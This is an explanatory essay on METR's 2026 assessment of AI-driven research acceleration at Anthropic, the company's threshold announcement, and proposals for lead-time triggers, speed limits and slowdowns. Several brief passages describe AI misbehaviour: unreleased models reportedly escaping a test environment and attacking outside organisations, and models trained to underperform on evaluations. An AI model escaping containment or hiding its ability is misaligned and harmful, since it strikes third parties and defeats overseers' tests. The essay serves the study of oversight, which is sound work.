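| METR's overall judgement, including evidence the public can't see | about 2 |

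The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. As Brinsa explains, it leaves out the choice of which models to include. The wider range comes from METR changing its assumptions, particularly about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed. Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so neither an acceleration of only 10 percent nor a near tripling can be ruled out.

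METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the company's later progress look too fast, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have exaggerated the change. In addition, the company's tests are becoming too easy for its best models.

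Evidence from unreleased models strengthened the case that progress had sped up. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so it could include models the public never saw. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at released models could argue that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The newer internal models don't fit that explanation. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

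For the second condition, METR had to work out what caused the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Factors other than AI probably contributed a lot in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. By October 2026, METR guessed that about 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI, though Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

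Whether that is enough depends on how one reads the policy. If progress is running at 1.9 times its old speed and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has raised the speed to about 1.7 times. That is short of a threshold that requires AI by itself to double progress. In Cotra's summary of the July policy, total progress has to double and AI has to be a plausible cause, which is easier to meet.

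### What the public can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing what it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

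Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, responded that he agreed with much of METR's conclusions. He wrote that AI was accelerating the company's work, though it was hard to determine by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive.

His reason is serious, because publishing a faster method could shorten every company's lead time. But it applies less well to some other limits on outside scrutiny. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access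 to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

Even the full evidence might not have settled the matter. METR said that much of what it saw was open to several interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them.

### Cotra's calculation

On 6 November, Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold because METR's findings met the policy's two conditions: the speed of progress had roughly doubled, and AI was the main reason it was still that high. Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the investigation or seen the unredacted report.

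Cotra also worked out how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers if this is true. AI progress depends on training compute and on the efficiency of training methods, and AI researchers mostly improve the second. If each used to contribute one unit of progress per year, doubling the total means going from two units to four. With compute still contributing one, better methods must contribute three, or three times as much as before. If better methods had contributed two-thirds of progress, they would need to contribute 2.5 times as much. She uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

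Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times faster requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 because researchers find the easiest improvements first and need ever more help to keep up the faster pace.

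This agrees surprisingly well with informal Slack polls, in which Anthropic staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, whereas AI now lets them try far more ideas. But an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

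Anthropic had expected the threshold to be much harder to reach. In the spring, when staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, the company thought that doubling overall progress would take about a 40-fold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* casts doubt on even the fourfold figure, if it means that AI help is worth as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast, in meetings as well as in coding.

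Most of the gap between 10 and 40 can come from the assumed weight of labour relative to experiments. If better methods used to contribute two-thirds of progress, and labour matters as much as experiments, a 12-fold gain in labour makes total progress 2.6 times as fast. If labour has a quarter of the weight and experiments the rest, the same gain makes total progress 1.6 times as fast. Both figures ignore the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The same staff poll could therefore put Anthropic well above the threshold or well below it, which is why METR also looked at the models' scores.

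Cotra also considers what would happen if each improvement made the next one faster. A naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This illustrates how quickly the process might compound, but it is not a finding about Anthropic, and METR published no forecast of future models. Still, the result surprised people who had studied the question closely. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

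### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it also had to describe its risks to investors. In an amended prospectus at the start of November, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic told TechCrunch that its current models had not reached the threshold but that future ones might soon, according to *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026).

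METR's two documents and Cotra's post appeared later that week. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and wrote in its system card that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it filed a second amendment to the prospectus, saying it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

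*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the two statements are compatible, because the system card assesses one model, while the prospectus includes the progress that Anthropic expects from later ones. It is less clear why the company changed its mind in about a week. METR's report is an obvious candidate, but Anthropic already had all of METR's evidence and more, and in August it had privately thought a figure above two was plausible.

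The announcement had few visible consequences. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, and its president Max Tegmark condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. Mythos 5.2 had already been released. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current, so it had neither loosened the threshold after crossing it nor added to the measures that crossing it triggers. Investors and the public had learned something important, but disclosure, unlike some safeguards, doesn't protect a model's weights or prevent misuse.

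### How well did the trigger work?

Because the policy used the word "expect", Anthropic could act on a trend without waiting to confirm it in a particular model. If the policy had counted only observed progress, Anthropic's own assessment of Mythos 5.2 would have left the threshold unmet.

The trigger may still have been late. According to METR, the models of 15 July could already have crossed the threshold. If they had, Anthropic took almost four months to announce it, which at twice the old speed is nearly eight months of progress at the old rate. The delay would be tolerable for a safeguard that needs a few weeks, but it would use up most of a 6-month margin.

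The measurements are also too imprecise to show whether the ratio has crossed a threshold of exactly 2. If METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects all the uncertainty, and that uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 37 percent chance that the true ratio is at least 2. A company that relied on the central estimate of 1.9 would wait, while one that required only a 10 percent chance would act immediately. With the same spread, the second company would have acted even at an estimate of 1.7, when the chance was about 15 percent.

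A lead-time rule would be less sensitive to such small differences. Suppose a dangerous ability is 30 AECI points away and the old pace was 15.5 points a year.

| Speed compared with the old pace | Lead time |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 21 months |
| 1.9 | 12.2 months |
| 2.0 | 11.6 months |
| 2.9 | 8 months |

Anthropic has crossed its threshold if progress is 2 times as fast, but not if it is 1.9 times as fast, and that difference changes the lead time by less than three weeks. A developer that needed 18 months, including its margin, would start in either case. It would still have to consider the figure of 1.1, which would let it wait three months, and it would have to know that the ability was 30 points away. The main practical advantage of a speed threshold is that nobody has to know that distance.

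Anthropic also judged itself. It wrote the definition, held the data, decided what METR could publish and announced the result. Its incentives were mixed, since fast progress might attract investors while a safety warning might alarm them or invite regulation. Its control over the process let it publish only the more reassuring side of a close call in its August report without breaking any rule. Outsiders learned about the other side only because METR had seen the private version.

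The episode is a better test of whether a company will notice and report a change in the speed of progress than of whether a trigger gets safeguards ready in time. Anthropic hadn't published how long it would need to put in place the safeguards that faster progress would require, or the date by which they had to work. Even if it had announced in July that the threshold had been crossed, outsiders couldn't have judged whether that was early enough.

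## How could a lead-time trigger withstand false alarms and manipulation?

Unlike Anthropic, a developer could publish in advance how long its safeguards will take and let outsiders help decide when they are due. The example trigger below shows how this could work. No company uses it, and its numbers are invented.

### An illustrative trigger

A company is worried that someone will steal a model capable of serious hacking. The safeguard is a more secure computing cluster to hold the model's weights.

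| Part | Choice in the example |
|---|---|
| Threshold | an AI agent that breaks into at least half of 20 sealed test networks within a week, without human help |
| Response time | 12 months, which is how long the company took to build a smaller cluster of the same kind |
| Margin | 3 months for construction delays, plus 1 month for confirming an alarm |
| Percentile | the 20th, because the company considers finishing a month late four times as bad as finishing a month early |
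| Estimators | five separate groups, each giving a date every month; the company uses the median |
| Persistence | the lead time must be 16 months or less for two months running, unless it falls below 12 |
| Action | after one low estimate, test again and order parts that can be cancelled; after two, start building with money the board has already approved |
| Default | if fewer than three groups can give a credible estimate, start building |

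If the lead time falls below the time still needed to finish the cluster, the company must also slow its development of more capable models until the two match.

### One false alarm and one real acceleration

| Estimate made in | Lead time | Estimated date | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 24 months | January 2029 | nothing |
| February | 23 months | January 2029 | nothing |
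| March | 14 months | May 2028 | tests again, orders parts |
| April | 21 months | January 2029 | cancels the parts |
| May | 20 months | January 2029 | nothing |
| June | 19 months | January 2029 | nothing |
| July | 16 months | November 2028 | tests again, orders parts |
| August | 13 months | September 2028 | starts building |
| September | 11 months | August 2028 | continues building |

In March, a new model breaks into far more test networks than anyone expected. The company tries it on newly built networks, where it does much worse, and discovers that the training data included solutions to the old ones. In July and August, new models do better on the fresh networks too, so the second alarm is real.

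The cluster is ready in August 2028, the date by which the September forecast gives the capability a one-in-five chance of arriving. Without the extra month of margin, the limit would have been 15 months instead of 16, and the company would not have confirmed the alarm until September and would have finished a month late.

If each monthly estimate had an independent 10 percent chance of being falsely low, a company that acted on a single low estimate would have at least one false alarm in 72 percent of years. Waiting for two low estimates in a row would cut that to about 10 percent. But the errors aren't independent if the same faulty test affects both estimates, which is why the company has to use new networks for the second one.

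A company without a persistence rule would have started building in March and finished five months early. This false alarm would have done little harm, because the secure cluster would still be there when the company needed it. A false alarm that made the company stop training would do much more harm, so the first low estimate should trigger only steps that the company can reverse.

### Do false alarms make people ignore the next one?

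In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. They estimated that a similar tornado would kill 12 to 29 percent more people and injure 14 to 32 percent more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. People who have sheltered for nothing may take the next warning less seriously, although casualty figures can't show why somebody didn't shelter.

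*Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties* (2008) found that warnings reduced injuries by more than 40 percent at some lead times. Deaths fell as lead time increased to about 15 minutes, but were higher with longer warnings than with no warning. A handful of very deadly tornadoes caused that last result, so it is poor evidence that long warnings do harm. A 2009 paper by the same researchers concluded that false alarms and lead time had effects of about the same size, so forecasters couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes.

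Surveys conflict on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on tornado warnings. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) found that fewer people took protective action in counties with more false alarms. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), which surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States, found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio didn't predict whether people took shelter. This may be because residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

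A company's board is small, and its members will remember every alarm and what it cost, so even one expensive false alarm could make them reluctant to act again. But someone can explain to them exactly what went wrong. In the example, the company should publish the reason for the March alarm and say how it has changed the test.

### Keeping the threshold in place

A company close to a threshold has an incentive to redefine it, and sometimes a good reason, as when the March alarm showed that the old networks were useless. The company can run the old and new definitions side by side for 12 months, the length of the response time, and act on whichever gives the earlier date. It could then improve a bad test without gaining time. If the old test is plainly broken, the outside groups rather than the company should decide whether to drop it early.

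The company could also cheat by training its models to do badly on the test. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses this risk for tests of AI research ability. It suggests that auditors could give a model extra training on the tested tasks to bring out hidden ability, and have AI systems search the company's research records for signs of cheating.

Another objection is that the threshold measures the wrong thing. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. If so, a trigger based on the time left until a capability arrives may prompt action years before there is much to protect against. The objection is strong in the case of job losses, which depend on wide adoption.

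This argument is weaker for hacking, because a thief can use a stolen model at once. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, describe how unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and attacked outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face, before any customer had adopted them. But Kapoor and his colleagues also call for more work on society's resilience, which helps whichever date is right. If hospitals and power companies patch their systems faster, a given hacking ability does less damage, and the company may be able to set its threshold higher.

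Fist and Khan also think concrete thresholds could help people who disagree about the future of automated AI research to compromise, much as Painter argued that if-then commitments could.

### Who estimates the date?

A company that estimates its own deadline can postpone expensive work by choosing a later date. Taking the median of estimates from the company and four other groups limits its influence. For example, the five lead times might be 14, 19, 21, 22 and 25 months, with the company's own estimate the longest. If the company raised its figure to 60, the mean would rise from about 20 months to 27, but the median would stay at 21.

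This protection fails if all five groups rely on the same information and the company controls it. Outside forecasters are independent, but they usually don't know how good the unreleased models are. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with roughly the access of an employee, can find out. According to Amodei, Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and wants the law to require them at every leading company. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic, says the company plans to use several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Those evaluators would also check published figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

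Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also doubts that a company can restrain itself against its commercial interests, and notes that Amodei's worries did not make him delay selling shares to the public.

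An evaluator who reports a lead time of 13 months can't make the company build safeguards or penalize it for failing to. But evaluators can still embarrass a company whose estimate is too optimistic, and they need to reveal less for a trigger than for a full investigation. Anthropic removed much of METR's evidence, but METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and a single date is that kind of conclusion. The best arrangement would probably combine evaluators inside the company with forecasters outside it, all paid by someone other than the company.

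The default requires the company to start work on safeguards when the outside groups give no estimate, so that it can't delay the work by refusing to share test results. The groups could abuse this default by withholding their estimates to force the company to act, so the rules should let the company replace a group that had full access and still gave no date.

### Forecasts that change what happens

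In the example, the company must slow down if the lead time gets too short, so the forecast affects when the capability arrives. Suppose the capability is 10 months away at full speed, but 18 months away if the company slows down. Forecasters who expect the rule to work will answer 18 months. That is above the limit of 16, so the company doesn't slow down, and the capability arrives in 10. To avoid this, the company should ask forecasters to assume that the trigger never fires.

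Nobody can score that forecast if the company slows down, so the estimators should also forecast the next model's result on the test networks.

Publishing the date might also speed up rivals. If a company says it expects a powerful capability in 13 months, competitors learn that it thinks the capability is feasible, and they may invest more to get there first. There is no direct evidence on how strong this effect would be, but Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says more bluntly that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence induces others to join it.

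Secrecy can also lead companies to race. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that companies can currently judge a rival's progress from its approximate computing power. If better software let a company advance quickly without more chips, its rivals could no longer rule out that it was racing ahead and might rush in response. A credible lead-time estimate of 20 months could reassure them.

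A reasonable compromise is to send each company's date to a regulator immediately, publish only the earliest date across the industry, and release the individual companies' estimates a year later so that outsiders can score them. Some information would still get out, because anyone who knew the rule in the example could infer from the start of construction that the company's lead time had fallen to 16 months or less.

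### Prepare faster or slow down?

Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) distinguishes the abilities to develop AI safely, to evaluate and forecast risk, and to restrain development. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote it in a personal capacity.) With a lead-time trigger, the company uses forecasts to decide when to act. It can then shorten its response time by preparing faster, or lengthen the lead time by slowing development.

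In September, the company's lead time is 11 months and the cluster needs another 11 months of construction. If construction falls two months behind, the company could hire more contractors to catch up. Otherwise it has to spread 11 months of development over 13, working at about 85 percent of full speed. If it notices the same delay only when four months remain, it has to slow down more sharply, to 67 percent, to spread four months of development over six.

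Preparing faster is usually easier to defend, since it costs the company money but doesn't hold back useful products. Fist and Khan want the American government to begin with steps that would do little harm even if the risks turned out to be small, such as better monitoring of automated AI research and stronger defences. They worry that a government caught unprepared would choose something much cruder, such as a recently proposed ban on AI data centres. But some kinds of preparation can't be sped up by spending more. Special chips take years to design, and Fist and Khan doubt that society could deploy defences against an engineered virus as quickly as it can patch software.

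Moving technical staff from capability research to safety and security work will bring safeguards sooner and delay the next models, if the staff are effective in their new roles. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that dozens of Anthropic's technical staff had made this move and that more than 100 others were following.

### Forethought's speed limit

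Forethought proposes that a company work out how fast it can safely improve its AI, and promise to go no faster. For instance, if a company needs three months to test each model properly, and can trust its tests only for models up to 4 ECI points stronger than the last, its limit would be 16 points a year. Faster progress would also leave less time for outside review, and for whistleblowers to speak up if the company broke its own rules.

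The limit is one of several protections against AI making software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. If a company used to halve the computing power needed to train a given model every 12 months, at triple that speed it would do so every 4 months, an eightfold gain in a year. Forethought wants companies to pause earlier, when AI has doubled the speed, unless they already have strong protections such as security against state attackers.

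To avoid reacting to a few lucky months, the company would look for three years' worth of progress within 18 months, a far longer persistence rule than the one in the example. If progress suddenly doubled, confirmation would take 18 months, longer than building the secure cluster. Forethought therefore allows a shorter version, one year's progress in six months, if AI is very likely the cause. It also adds a separate test of whether AI can do research tasks by itself, in case the acceleration is too sudden for either version to catch.

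The speed limit has two large exceptions. A company may exceed it to avoid falling behind "a demonstrably less cautious competitor", and may adopt a new policy with a higher limit. Both are understandable in a voluntary promise, but they let the company avoid the limit just when it starts to constrain it. A notice period as long as the response time would make the second exception safer.

### Amodei's waiting periods

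Amodei wants Congress to impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait. In the meantime, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, as an experiment. It has also delayed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January.

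Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much time these measures would gain. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimated the effect of a stricter measure that would limit research on new capabilities to 15 percent of a company's computing power.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
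| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks for fully automated AI research, 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively |
| 15 percent limit from January 2027 | about a year for the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself |

These are rough results from people at the AI Futures Project, which campaigns for a bigger slowdown, and Lifland thinks the figure for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. The figure is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during those six weeks. According to Constantin, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views can be right, since Anthropic could lose much of its lead over its rivals while everyone gains hardly any more time to prepare.

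Häggström (2026) calculates in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that even if six more generations of models remain before humans lose control, waiting 14 days for each would total only 84 days. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait until its competitors do. In his view, a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever others do.

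Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, because it would delay AI's benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also thinks halting and later resuming from a worse position would be a blunder. He is more open to adjusting the speed, but complains that nobody has defined what that means in practice.

### The AI Futures Project's plan

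The AI Futures Project has tried to define it, with four options for the American government:

- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models
- minimum shares of computing power for other uses, such as 70 percent for serving customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies must publish
- a ban on using any model for AI research until perhaps nine months after its training ended
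- a limit on each company's estimated risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month

The AI Futures Project recommends starting with the simplest option and moving towards the last, a probability trigger, with either the second or the third in between. It admits that with a probability trigger, companies would press the assessors to call their AI safe, and a hostile government could use the assessors' judgements to punish a company it disliked.

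The ban on newer models would slow a company's research more when AI is improving quickly, because a nine-month-old model would then be far behind the latest one. People who doubt that AI will ever speed up research dramatically might therefore accept the ban, since they would expect the company to lose little. Westover favours a six-month version as a stopgap, partly because a company that visibly gives something up now is more believable than one that promises to stop later.

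Limits on computing power give companies an incentive to relabel their work. A company could call an experiment safety research, or pay an outside firm to generate training data. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather restrict some harmless work than let useful capability research escape the limits, so some real safety work would suffer. On their project's site, Dean and Larsen concede that their basic disclosure method wouldn't withstand companies determined to cheat, but argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent.

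The most common objection to any American slowdown is that China could catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. A year would be enough to build the cluster in the example from scratch, but not to develop new security chips. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and therefore require an international agreement.

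Members of the AI Futures Project disagree on whether to slow AI development aggressively now. They are confident about doing so roughly when AI can fully automate coding, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. But they warn that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached that point, it may have passed more dangerous ones. Slowing down also takes time, because a government has to find auditors, negotiate their access and learn to spot cheating. So they all support trying a moderate slowdown immediately, such as reserving 5 to 20 percent of computing power for published safety research.
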